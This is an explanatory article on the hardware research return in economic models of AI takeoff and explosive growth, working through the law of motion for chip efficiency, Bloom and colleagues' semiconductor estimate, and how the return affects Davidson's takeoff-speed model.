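# Returns to hardware research in models of AI takeoff and explosive growth

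## What a hardware return measures

Models of AI takeoff are sets of equations that economists and AI researchers use to estimate how fast artificial intelligence would improve, and how fast the economy would grow, once AI systems do much of the work that people do now. In most of them, computation is the main ingredient of AI progress, because more of it trains more capable systems and runs more copies of them. These models therefore need a number for how much computer chips improve when more research goes into them. That number is the hardware return, or r_H, and published values cluster near 5.

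The hardware return matters because of a feedback loop. If AI systems do the research that improves the chips they run on, better chips let more AI systems run, and these do more chip research. Growth in this loop accelerates only if doubling the input more than doubles the output. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, illustrates this with a system that reinvests a tenth of its output. With 200 units of input, the system produces 20 units and reinvests 2, so its input grows by 1%. If 400 units of input produce 40, input still grows by 1%. If they produce 80, it grows by 2%, and if 800 units then produce 320, it grows by 4%. The note's historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to grow from 200 million to 400 million and about 40 years to grow from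 3.2 billion to 6.4 billion. More people grew more food, and they also found better ways of growing it.

Chip research here means the design and engineering work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML. The return r_H does not cover building more chip factories, which is a separate feedback loop that needs robots or human builders.

### The law of motion

Hardware efficiency, H, is the amount of computation that a dollar of chips buys, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and the world economy by the research institute Epoch AI, an Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, or about 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar. Other models count all the FLOP that a chip performs in its lifetime. If chip lifetimes stay constant, the two measures grow at the same rate and yield the same r_H.

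Most of the models share one equation for how H changes:

growth rate of H = θ · H^(−β) · I^λ

The economist Charles Jones introduced this model in 1995 to describe the productivity of whole economies. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to fit the model to data, notes that others have since applied it to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine.

I is the research input, whatever goes into research in a given year, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. The parallelisation exponent, λ, measures how much the rate of progress rises when more research goes on at once. Doubling the research doubles the rate of progress if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only 1.41 if λ = 0.5, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another's results. The diminishing-returns exponent, β, measures how quickly further progress gets harder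 as efficiency rises. At β = 0.5, each doubling of H divides the growth rate from a given research effort by 1.41. If β were zero, a research staff of constant size could keep improving chips by the same percentage every year, and if it were negative, each advance would make the next one easier.

Now suppose that research input and H both grow at steady rates. The left side of the equation is then constant, so the right side must be constant too, and the rise in I^λ has to cancel the fall in H^(−β) exactly. That happens when λ times the growth rate of input equals β times the growth rate of H, or

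growth rate of H = (λ/β) × growth rate of input

The hardware return, r_H = λ/β, is the number of times H doubles when research input doubles. If r_H is 5, doubling the input multiplies H by 2^5, or 32. If r_H is 1.8, it multiplies H by about 3.5.

The gain takes time to arrive. If research doubles overnight, the growth rate of H immediately rises by a factor of 2^λ. Growth then slows as H rises, until it returns to its old rate, with H at 2^r_H times the level it would otherwise have reached. Forethought defines its return on cumulative research, which is equivalent under steady growth because cumulative research then grows at the same rate as yearly research.

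Different values of λ and β can also give the same return. The return is 5 both when λ = 1 and β = 0.2 and when λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. These two cases are indistinguishable under slow, steady growth, but they differ when research surges suddenly, as it does in takeoff models. Each doubling of effort then doubles the rate of progress in the first case but raises it by only 41% in the second.

Under the steady-growth relation, dividing the growth rate of H by the growth rate of the input gives a quick estimate of r_H. Erdil and colleagues call this the naive method and warn that its results can differ from more careful estimates by a factor of three or more. A more basic problem is that the equation has less empirical support than its popularity suggests. In US productivity data, they could not reject the hypothesis that the measured research input had no effect on progress. They did find an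 effect in computer chess, where their data were best, but could not rule out that progress had attracted the researchers rather than the reverse.

### When progress speeds up

Let AI do all the chip research, and hold the yearly budget for chips fixed. The number of AI researchers that the budget can run then rises in proportion to H, so that I = kH for some constant k. Putting this into the law of motion gives

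growth rate of H = c · H^(λ−β)

where c combines θ and k. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as H rises, and chips improve faster and faster. If the two are equal, growth continues at a constant rate. If λ is smaller, growth slows down, although H itself keeps going up. Since λ > β is the same condition as λ/β > 1, progress accelerates only if r_H is above 1. This is the acceleration threshold. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, derive it in the same way for AI software, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) arrives at the same condition.

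Above the threshold, each doubling of H multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β). In the two earlier cases with a return of 5, each doubling takes 57% as long as the one before when λ = 1 and β = 0.2, and 76% as long when λ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. If the first doubling took two years, infinitely many doublings would take less than five years in the first case and a little over eight in the second. Economists call this hyperbolic growth, in which a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. The infinity is not a literal forecast. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked equations of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year, and that some problems have to be solved in sequence no matter how much research labour is available.

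The step I = kH is a rougher approximation for chips than for software, because a better algorithm can run immediately on every existing machine, while a better chip improves only machines built and bought afterwards. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because manufacturing and construction cycles for hardware take years. In the simple model, this delay slows the loop without moving the threshold, because the installed stock of chips still eventually grows with H. The derivation also assumes that people no longer do any chip research. While they still do some of it and AI cannot fully replace them, research input rises less than in proportion to H, and a return only slightly above 1 is no longer enough.

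Better software raises effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a new algorithm halves the operations that a task requires, the same hardware provides twice as much effective compute. The software return, r_S, is the equivalent of r_H for research on algorithms. When AI does both kinds of research, the number of AI researchers grows with both chips and algorithms, so Forethought adds the two returns. Progress then accelerates if r_H + r_S is above 1. For example, it would accelerate if both returns were 0.6, although neither would be enough alone.

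The threshold also depends on other assumptions. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models an economy that can pay for more research and more machinery as it grows. The condition for explosive growth is then r + d > 1, where r is the return to research for the whole economy and d is the returns to scale on inputs that investment can build up. If d is close to 1, even a small r is enough to meet the condition.

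Scarce inputs make acceleration harder. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider software research that needs both researchers and computation for experiments. They find that if researchers are a poor substitute for computation and the supply of computation is fixed, progress accelerates only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) splits the software return into separate returns for efficiency and capability, and the smaller of the two has to exceed 1. So r_H = 1 is the threshold of the simplest model, and interpreting a published return requires knowing which condition it has to meet.

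### The letter φ

Readers who go to the original papers will meet φ in two incompatible roles. In *GATE* it stands where β stands above. The older growth literature, and Whitfill and Wu with it, writes the equation for the absolute yearly gain in efficiency instead of the percentage gain. That means multiplying both sides by the level of efficiency, which adds 1 to the exponent, so φ there equals 1 − β. (The letter A in the table is the general symbol for the level of a technology, of which H is one example.)

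| Source | How diminishing returns enter | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | growth rate ∝ A^(−β) | β |
| *GATE* | growth rate ∝ H^(−φ_H) | φ_H = β |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | growth rate ∝ A^(−φ) | φ = β |
| Whitfill and Wu | yearly gain ∝ A^φ | φ = 1 − β |

In the older notation, the threshold is φ + λ > 1, which is equivalent to λ/β > 1. Confusing the two conventions can reverse a conclusion. If λ = 0.6 and φ = 0.8, β is 0.2 and the return is 3 under the older convention, well above the threshold, but under *GATE*'s convention β is 0.8 and the return is 0.75, below it.

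### Ceilings, takeoff and explosive growth

The law of motion never stops progress. Ord (2026) observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that diminishing returns in standard growth models look the same at every scale, so they alone cannot end progress. Real chips face limits, including the speed of light and the minimum energy that a computation must turn into heat. To include these limits, modellers add a hardware ceiling, the highest value of H that the model allows.

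*GATE* imposes the ceiling by multiplying the growth rate from the law of motion by a factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling, in proportion to the orders of magnitude remaining. If the ceiling is a million times today's efficiency, then after H has risen a thousandfold, half of the orders of magnitude remain and growth runs at half the rate the law alone would give. With a ceiling, growth can accelerate only temporarily, during the early part of an S-curve. A higher r_H makes H approach the ceiling faster but does not raise the ceiling.

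The models use r_H to calculate two kinds of result. One is takeoff speed, the time AI takes to pass from one level of capability to a much higher one, so a smaller figure means a faster takeoff. In Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, it is the time from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The hardware return affects takeoff speed because better chips supply part of the effective compute AI needs to get from the lower level to the higher.

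In the policy literature, "explosive growth" usually means economic growth about ten times faster than today's, but in the 2026 innovation-network model by Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek it means growth whose rate keeps rising without limit. A model with a hardware ceiling may well produce the tenfold speed-up for some decades even if it rules out a growth rate that rises without limit.

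### Three ways to count research

The law of motion has a single term for research input, I, and no statistical office publishes a series for it. Modellers have measured I as the number of researchers, as all inputs together (researchers plus their laboratories, equipment and computing time) or as dollars spent. In each case they use the same record of chip prices and the same growth rate of H, but they divide that growth rate by a different growth rate of I.

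Suppose, for illustration, that H grows by 30% a year and research spending, adjusted for general inflation, grows by 10%. The return per doubling of dollars is then 3. If part of the extra spending goes to raising researchers' wages by 4% a year, spending divided by wages grows by about 6%, and the return on all inputs, counted in researcher-equivalents, is 5. If headcount grows by only 5%, because equipment per researcher also increases, the return per doubling of headcount is 6.

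That last figure includes the effect of growing equipment, so it does not mean that doubling the researchers alone would double H six times. The effect of adding researchers without adding equipment depends on the researchers' share of total research input. If 10% more researchers with the same equipment add 5% to the total input, the return on researchers alone is half the return on all inputs, or 2.5. Chan and colleagues make the same distinction for software. Their return covers labour only, with the stock of computation roughly constant, so it is lower than a return on all inputs would be.

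The best measure depends on the scenario. If millions of AI researchers suddenly join the chip industry while its laboratories stay the same, the return on labour alone is the right measure. If the laboratories expand in step, the return on all inputs is better. *GATE* measures inputs in dollars, partly for simplicity and partly because total investment becomes the more natural measure as research depends less on people.

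Doubling research spending may not double the amount of research, because a large increase in budgets bids up wages. Dividing spending by wages corrects for some of this, but Erdil and colleagues warn that the correction may be incomplete, since the next researcher a company hires may be less productive than its average one. AI labour could reverse this pattern, because its price falls as H rises. A return measured while human wages were rising would then be a poor guide to how much research a dollar buys.

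After choosing a unit, a modeller also has to decide whose research counts. For chess programs, Erdil and colleagues contrast the few people who work on the leading engines with everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from a smaller base, so counting only that group gives a lower return for the same progress. For chips, a modeller could count only the designers at a few companies, or also include the makers of lithography machines, the chemists who develop new materials and the programmers of design tools.

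## 2017 to 2023: chip data and the first explosive-growth analyses

Most of the hardware returns in later models of AI takeoff come from one case study of the semiconductor industry, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2020). The paper examined whether a fixed number of researchers can keep a technology improving by a fixed percentage every year, as many growth models assume. It covered chips, crops, medicines, listed companies and the US economy as a whole. The first economists to ask whether AI could cause explosive growth did not use the chip estimate. Where they needed a research return, they used one for the whole economy, which is about a sixteenth as large.

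### The chip estimate

Bloom and colleagues measured progress in chips by transistor density, the number of transistors that manufacturers fit on a chip. It has doubled about every two years, a regularity known as Moore's law. This is growth of 35% a year with continuous compounding, or 41% with annual compounding. They measured research input by dividing spending on semiconductor research and development by the wages of highly skilled workers. The result is an "effective number of researchers", the number that the spending could have hired. It therefore counts all inputs in researcher-equivalents.

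Between 1971 and 2014, the number of effective researchers rose more than 18-fold, or about 6.8% a year, while density kept growing at 35% a year. Each effective researcher in 2014 thus contributed about an eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971.

The paper measures diminishing returns by applying the law of motion, with λ set to 1, to the two trends. Under steady growth, β is then the growth rate of research divided by the growth rate of density, which the authors round to 7/35, or 0.2. The return is 1/β, or 5. Counting doublings gives the same answer. Over 43 years, density doubled about 21 times and research input doubled a little over four times, or about five doublings of density per doubling of research.

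This is the naive method that Erdil and colleagues warn about, and it doesn't test whether the extra research caused the progress. The estimate of β also assumes that λ is 1. A modeller who combines the paper's β = 0.2 with a lower λ from elsewhere gets a lower return than the data imply.

Transistor density is also an imperfect measure of hardware efficiency, because a chip with twice as many transistors may cost more and may not do twice as many operations. *Explosive growth from AI automation*, the 2023 review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, cites a 2022 estimate by Hobbhahn and Besiroglu that the price of computation halves roughly every 2.5 years. At that rate, H grows by about 28% a year, and dividing this by 6.8% gives a return of about 4. The division is rough because the two figures come from different periods, but it shows that the choice of output series can change r_H by a fifth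 even when the research data stay the same.

Other critics object to measuring progress in percentages at all, which the OECD describes as the central issue in the dispute over the paper. Doubling the transistor count from a billion to two billion adds far more transistors than going from a thousand to two thousand, so it may be unsurprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues grant that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

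The objection matters little for a hardware return, because the takeoff models use a ratio of doublings, which the percentage measure provides. It does affect how to interpret β = 0.2. The equation implies that with a constant number of chip researchers, density would have risen with roughly the fifth power of time. Each year would have added more transistors than the year before, but the percentage gain would have shrunk, so ideas in chips got harder to find only in the percentage sense.

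### The return for the whole economy

The paper applies the same method to the US economy. It measures progress as growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more workers and machines do not explain. It measures research input by dividing national investment in intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. That investment is mostly research and development but also includes software, books and films.

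| | Chips | US economy |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1971–2014 | 1930–2015 |
| Measure of progress | transistor density | total factor productivity |
| Growth of progress measure | 35% a year | about 1.5% a year |
| Growth of effective researchers | about 6.8% a year | 4.3% a year |
| β | 0.2 | 3.4 (2017), 3.1 (2020) |
| Implied return | 5 | 0.29 (2017), 0.32 (2020) |

A return of 0.32 means that doubling the country's research raises productivity by about 25%. Doubling chip research multiplies density by 32.

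The economy-wide figure is less precise than its two decimal places suggest. Productivity growth slowed over the period, so the result depends on which trend is used. The 2017 version divides the yearly fall in research productivity, about 5%, by productivity growth of 1.5%. Dividing the growth of research, 4.3%, by the same 1.5% would give a β of 2.9 and a return of 0.35. Either way, the return is far below 1, so research alone would not pass the acceleration threshold for the whole economy.

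Chips have a lower β than any other case in the paper except one of two measures for cotton. Estimates for corn run from 4.5 to 7.2, and those for listed companies from 0.9 to 1.8. Bloom and colleagues explain that research productivity still fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole because chip research grew so fast. Demand for better chips from nearly every industry justified spending on research long after each researcher's contribution had shrunk.

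### Growth models without a chip industry

Economists were also modelling AI and growth around this time, but few treated chips as a separate industry. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, describes AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's summary of the results, automated research could raise growth rates or even produce a singularity under certain conditions, but tasks that resist automation could keep growth low even when machines do nearly everything else. The model includes capital and ideas only in general terms and has no chip sector, so it has no return to hardware research.

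In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), William Nordhaus treats computing capital as a separate input that becomes cheaper much faster than other capital. He takes this price decline from historical trends and does not model it as a result of research. He tests whether computing can replace other inputs easily enough to account for a growing share of the economy, and his results suggest that a singularity is not near. A low return to chip research could change his result only by ending the price trend, and the model cannot represent that.

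In Robin Hanson's 2001 analysis, as Erdil and Besiroglu report it, the economy grows by 4.3% a year until machines can do most jobs, and then at about the rate at which computing capacity improves, which he put at 40% a year. If computing improved by 10% a year, growth after the transition would be about 10% instead. Hanson's forecast therefore depends heavily on the pace of chip progress, but it doesn't explain what sets that pace.

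### The argument from increasing returns

Tom Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), written for Open Philanthropy, combined these lines of research into a forecast. Davidson defines explosive growth as growth of more than 30% a year in gross world product, the combined output of all countries. Erdil and Besiroglu use a similar definition, but require output to exceed its previous peak by 30%, so that a recovery from a crash does not count. Both analyses rely mainly on the same argument.

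It begins with an economy whose technology never changes. Twice as many factories and workers should produce twice as much, since one could build a second copy of everything, which economists call the replication argument. In practice, a country can use part of its output to build more factories, but not to have more adults next year. Factories therefore accumulate faster than workers, and each new factory adds less output than the last.

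AI that can do any job a person can do would remove this obstacle. Companies could then buy labour in the form of computers, so the whole economy could double its inputs by investing. Output would also double, leaving more to invest, and this alone would produce steady exponential growth.

Research adds a further gain because a better production method, once discovered, can be used in every factory. If the economy spends a constant share of output on research, doubling output also doubles research, and productivity rises by a factor of 2^r, where r is the research return. With d again as the returns to scale on inputs that investment can build up, doubling those inputs multiplies output by 2^(d+r). If d + r is above 1, output more than doubles, so the next round of investment is proportionally larger and growth accelerates.

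Erdil and Besiroglu set r to 0.32, which Bloom and colleagues estimated for the whole economy. If replication holds exactly, d is 1, and doubling the inputs multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5. The condition for acceleration still holds for any d above 0.68. In the simplest accounting, growth could still accelerate if land, energy and other inputs that investment cannot expand contributed almost a third of output.

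Davidson used the argument to explain history as well as to forecast. The feedback between population and ideas sped up growth until about 1900. Then families in richer countries began to have fewer children, so extra output no longer produced extra workers. AI would restore the feedback, with extra output producing more computers instead of more people. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, he tentatively put the probability of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives.

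History provides some evidence for the theory behind the argument. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that the theory explains why growth accelerated before 1900, why it stopped accelerating in the twentieth century, and why long-run growth has stayed near the fastest rates of population growth, about 3% a year. They concede that data on the distant past are poor. Some economists think that institutions explain more of the record than population size does. If they are right, adding a billion AI workers may achieve less than the equations predict.

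This argument does not use a hardware return. The 0.32 comes from the same paper as the chip estimate, but it describes productivity in general, so setting r_H to 0.5 or 10 would not affect the condition d + r > 1. The two returns are still partly related, because better computers contributed to the productivity growth behind the 0.32, and r would have been somewhat lower without them. This does not change the conclusion when d is 1, since any positive r is then enough, but if d were only 0.7, a small reduction in r could overturn it. In the 2026 innovation-network model, by contrast, the chip data enter the explosion condition directly.

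### Digital workers and the price of computation

Erdil and Besiroglu also make a case that needs no technological progress at all. Hold technology constant, and let the economy invest in two things, ordinary capital and AI systems that each do the work of one person. How fast it grows depends on what share of output it invests, s, and on the hardware and electricity cost of an AI worker, c. With labour weighted at 0.7 in production, and with US figures of 165 million workers and $70 trillion of capital, they find that growth exceeds 30% a year if c is below s^(10/7) × $150,000. Rearranging their result gives

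growth rate = 30% × s × ($150,000 / c)^0.7

They estimate c by dividing the computation a human brain performs in a year by the computation per year that a dollar buys. For the brain they use the researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year. For chips they use 2 × 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar. An AI worker then costs $15,000, and an economy that invests 20% of its output grows by 30% a year. Western countries have saved 20% of their output in the past, and several East Asian countries have saved considerably more.

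The chip figure's derivation assumes an H100 that costs $30,000, runs for three years at 40% of its peak speed and uses another $30,000 of energy. These numbers give about 2.5 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar over the chip's life, or about 0.8 × 10^18 per year of operation. One AI worker would need about 0.6 of a chip, which costs $18,000 without energy or $36,000 with it. At those costs, the investment rate required for 30% growth rises to 23% or 37%, respectively. The calculation also ignores depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that if chips and other capital lost 30% of their value each year, the required rate would double from 20% to 40%.

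Uncertainty about how much computation it takes to match the brain matters more. At 10^16 FLOP per second, the upper end of Carlsmith's estimates as Erdil and Besiroglu use them, an AI worker costs $150,000, and an economy that invests 20% grows by only 6% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that explosive growth looks unlikely in this case at current prices, but they answer that prices will fall. If the price of computation halves every 2.5 years, it drops by a factor of ten in a little over eight years, enough to bring growth back to 30%. They note that this argument is more persuasive if AI able to replace workers in general is still 10 to 20 years away, long enough for hardware to become one or two orders of magnitude cheaper. Better algorithms could reduce the cost further.

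This calculation extrapolates chip progress from its past trend. The model does not link that trend to research spending, so economic growth does not speed up chip progress and a shortage of researchers would not slow it. Whether that assumption is safe depends on the hardware return, r_H, which the model leaves out. If chip research stopped growing and λ = 1, the law of motion implies that the tenfold fall in price would take about 11 years instead of eight with an r_H of 5, and more than 30 years with an r_H of 1. A low return would therefore not affect the basic calculation, which holds prices constant, but it would remove much of the fallback for the case in which brains are expensive to imitate, unless research grew very quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on falling hardware costs again when they argue that regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, since cheaper computation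 makes limits on AI harder to enforce.

The price trend also leaves out demand. Buying hundreds of millions of AI workers at once would probably push up chip prices. Many jobs would also need a robot as well as a computer. Erdil and Besiroglu mention both problems and put the cost of an industrial welding robot at around $100,000, several times their estimate for the computing hardware.

They take more seriously the objection that AI workers, unlike human workers, add no consumers. Doubling the human population may double world output simply because there are twice as many people to feed, house and entertain. With AI workers, all the extra output has to raise the consumption of existing people, which may be harder without new products. They reply that consumption could still grow a great deal with existing technology, since raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest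 residents would increase output by orders of magnitude. But they still expect explosive growth to be significantly harder if AI cannot speed up research.

### Bottleneck tasks

The main economic objection to all of these arguments is the Baumol effect, which Aghion, Jones and Jones built into their model. When machines make some tasks very cheap, the economy spends a growing share of its money on the remaining tasks, and those tasks limit how fast it grows. For example, a hospital that automates all its paperwork still needs someone to turn patients in their beds.

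Erdil and Besiroglu reply by asking how much output would rise if AI automated only part of the economy. In their model, AI makes the automated tasks practically free, and the workers who used to do them move to the others. With an automation share of f, output is multiplied by

(1 − f)^((1 − ρ)/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. It is negative when tasks need each other, and the more negative it is, the tighter the bottleneck. If AI automates 90% of tasks and ρ is −1, output rises 100-fold. Part of this gain would remain even if tasks could not replace one another at all. Ten times as many people would then work on the last tenth of tasks, and output would rise tenfold. With half of tasks automated and ρ still at −1, the increase is only fourfold.

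Their range for ρ, from −1.2 to −0.14, comes from research on how easily capital replaces labour in the US economy. At −1.2, the increase with 90% automation is still about 68-fold. They think ρ would have to be below about −2 to rule out a massive increase. But the evidence concerns machines and workers as broad categories, and nobody has measured how well an abundance of AI-written software, for example, makes up for a shortage of electricians. The argument also depends on workers freed by automation being able to do the remaining jobs.

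Even a 100-fold increase is a one-time gain, which takes about 17 and a half years at 30% growth a year. If automation and the resulting growth were spread over three decades, average growth would stay below the explosive range. For growth to be explosive, the fourfold increase from automating half of all tasks would have to happen within about five years. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that long delays are possible and regard this argument as weaker than the other two. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

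The model's other weak point is the supply of chips. Tasks can become practically free only if the number of AI workers is practically unlimited. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most 100 million AI workers, fewer than the US labour force. If AI only supplied nine times as much input as people do, even full automation could raise output no more than tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu say the way to overcome this limit is to make more chips and more efficient ones, but they leave both outside the scope of the argument.

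## 2023: how far takeoff speed moved with the hardware return

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. The estimate comes from the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI research, chip research and the world economy. Its central hardware return is 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative research spending, which Davidson fitted to data on graphics chips. At least seven other inputs affected the takeoff time more than the hardware return did.

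### From eight years to three

The model ties AI's abilities to the effective compute in the largest training run, the process that produces a single AI system:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

In the central case, Davidson assumes that it would take 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms to train artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. He assumes that 10^32 FLOP would be enough for AI that can do 20% of those tasks, weighted by what people earned for them in 2020. Takeoff speed is then roughly the time needed to multiply effective compute by 10,000.

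A simple calculation that leaves out any help from AI gives a takeoff of eight years. Effective compute at first grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, partly because companies devote a larger share of the world's chips to one training run. When that share can rise no further, growth slows to about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. In the full simulation, which includes more delays and bottlenecks, takeoff lasts 12 years without help from AI and five years when AI does a growing part of the research.

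The three-year figure is the median, 2.9 years, of 10,000 runs with randomly drawn inputs. Davidson redrew any inputs that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research on AI and chips. This reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the takeoff time to about four years. Many draws also made AI and chip research easier to automate than other work, which removed about another year. A tenth of the runs took less than 0.8 years and a tenth took more than 12.5, not counting those in which full automation had not arrived by 2100.

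Progress in the simulation is continuous, without sudden jumps. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared the result to Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep to ski down. Davidson's personal forecast also has a median of three years. He gives more weight to a sudden jump in AI's abilities than the simulation does, but expects practical obstacles that the model omits to make takeoff about 30% longer.

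### The inputs that mattered most

Davidson changed the inputs one at a time from a conservative value to an aggressive one, and the hardware return was not among the seven with the largest effects on takeoff speed. The training requirement for AGI had the largest effect, followed by the gap between 20% and full automation, the parallelisation exponent λ, and the software return. The next three were how much easier AI research is to automate than other work, how much the remaining human tasks slow research, and how far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

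The training requirement matters so much partly because it limits the gap. If AGI needs only a thousand times more effective compute than today's largest training run, the gap cannot exceed three orders of magnitude. A lower requirement also leaves companies more room to increase the share of their chips they use for one run. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from 10^36 to about 10^31 FLOP, the median takeoff time fell from 2.9 to 1.7 years, and the 90th percentile fell from 12.5 to 6.1 years.

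He considers a gap of anywhere from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible. In the simple calculation without AI's help, crossing a gap of two orders of magnitude takes two or three years instead of eight. Using a larger share of the world's chips covers one of the two orders of magnitude, and covering the other takes the two or three years.

The central software return of 1.25 is based on the assumption that the algorithms for training AGI double in efficiency every 2.5 years, although most measurements in specific fields suggest a doubling every one to two years. According to Davidson, a less cautious assumption would move the forecast for AGI two to five years earlier and shorten takeoff.

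In Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*, the team that coded the model calls the exercise behind this ranking "a superficial sensitivity analysis". An input can also rank low because its range is narrow. Guesses about the training requirement differ by many orders of magnitude, while the hardware returns in Davidson's long *Takeoff speeds report* run only from 4.3 (for 2008 to 2018) to 7.1 (for 1970 to 2008). A low rank is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if the true return were 1.5.

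### Why a high return adds little

A simplified calculation, which is not Davidson's, helps explain the low rank. It uses the fully automated loop behind the acceleration threshold, in which research input rises in proportion to H, with no hardware ceiling and no delay between designing a chip and using it. If H initially grows at rate g, it grows at rate g · h^(λ−β) once it reaches h times its starting level.

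As H rises, the quantity h^−(λ−β) falls in a straight line from 1 to 0, by (λ−β) · g each year. When it reaches 0, h is infinite. Replacing β with λ/r_H gives

years until growth runs away = r_H / (λ · (r_H − 1) · g)

for any r_H above 1. The table uses λ = 1 and g = 27.5% a year with continuous compounding, which doubles H about every 2.5 years.

| r_H | r_H / (r_H − 1) | Years until growth runs away |
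|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 1.16 | 4.2 |
| 5.2 | 1.24 | 4.5 |
| 4.3 | 1.30 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 5.5 |
| 1.82 | 2.22 | 8.1 |
| 1.25 | 5.00 | 18 |

Raising the return from 4.3 to 7.1 saves only about half a year. Even an infinite return would leave 3.6 years, because r_H / (r_H − 1) never falls below 1. Small differences matter much more near the acceleration threshold, where a drop from 1.82 to 1.25 adds ten years. At 1 or below, there is no runaway growth.

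The starting growth rate and λ also affect the time at every value of r_H. Doubling the starting growth rate halves the time. Lowering λ to 0.4 with a return of 5.2 lengthens it from 4.5 years to about 11.

The parallelisation exponent, λ, also affects the starting growth rate. If AI suddenly did ten times as much chip research as people had done, g would rise tenfold at λ = 1, and the 4.5 years would shrink to less than six months. At λ = 0.4, g would rise only 2.5-fold, and the 11 years would shrink to about 4.5. This fits λ's high rank in the sensitivity analysis.

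The table holds g fixed, which is appropriate when people disagree about how to count past research, because the record of chip prices stays the same. The Full Takeoff Model, however, multiplies the growth of cumulative research spending by the return, so a higher return speeds up chip progress even before AI helps. If cumulative spending grows by 5.3% a year, returns of 4.3, 5.2 and 7.1 produce starting growth rates of 23%, 28% and 38%, and growth runs away after 5.7, 4.5 and 3.1 years. The hardware return therefore matters more in this calculation than in the table, but its effect is still small compared with what happens near the threshold, where a drop from 1.82 to 1.25 would add more than 50 years.

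### What the full model adds

The stylised loop begins roughly where Davidson's takeoff ends. Before that point, AI does only some of the research. In a post about the draft report, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he guesses that AI research would go about 1.3 times as fast if 20% of its cognitive tasks were automated, and about 1.8 times as fast if 40% were.

The model uses the same bottleneck formula as Erdil and Besiroglu, with ρ set to −0.5. The amount of research grows steeply as the share of automated tasks rises. Automating half of all research tasks multiplies it by two to eight, depending on how many AI systems work on them. Automating three-quarters multiplies it by four to 64.

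Chips are also only one of the three factors in effective compute. Leaving aside AI's own contribution, the *Takeoff speeds report* has spending on the largest training run growing by 97% a year at first, software by 31% and FLOP per dollar by about 23%, so better chips supply only about 15% of the total growth. After training runs reach their maximum share of the world's chips, spending growth falls to 22% and better chips supply about 30% of the total. A hardware return of 7.1 instead of 5.2 would make total growth about 6% faster in the early phase and 11% faster in the later one.

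Extra research spending also takes a long time to have its full effect. Davidson expects governments and companies to "wake up" to the value of AI, which in the model happens when AI can automate about 6% of tasks. Annual spending on chip research then grows by 17% a year instead of about 5%. Cumulative spending grows more slowly because it includes decades of earlier research, and its growth rate takes about eight years to pass 10%. After three years, the length of a median takeoff, cumulative spending would be growing by only about 7% a year, enough for H to grow by 36% a year. If it grew by 17% a year, H would grow by 88%.

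Davidson suspects that this makes the model too cautious, because spending might jump at once instead of growing faster. But he also doubts that the chip industry could use so much money well so quickly. The model caps spending on chip research at 1% of world output according to Davidson's summary of his report, and at 3% according to the report itself. At 17% growth, spending would take about 15 years to reach even the lower cap, so the cap has little effect on a three-year takeoff unless the economy changes a great deal.

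New chip designs then take one year to reach the market by default, or 2.5 years in a conservative setting, in case manufacturers need a new factory. The model also distinguishes chips made this year from those already in use, which further slows the effect of a better design.

Laboratory equipment also limits how fast chip research can go. Davidson's "wild guess" is that if an unlimited number of AI workers did all the cognitive work, but laboratories got no new equipment, the research would go about 100 times faster. The stylised formula does not include this limit.

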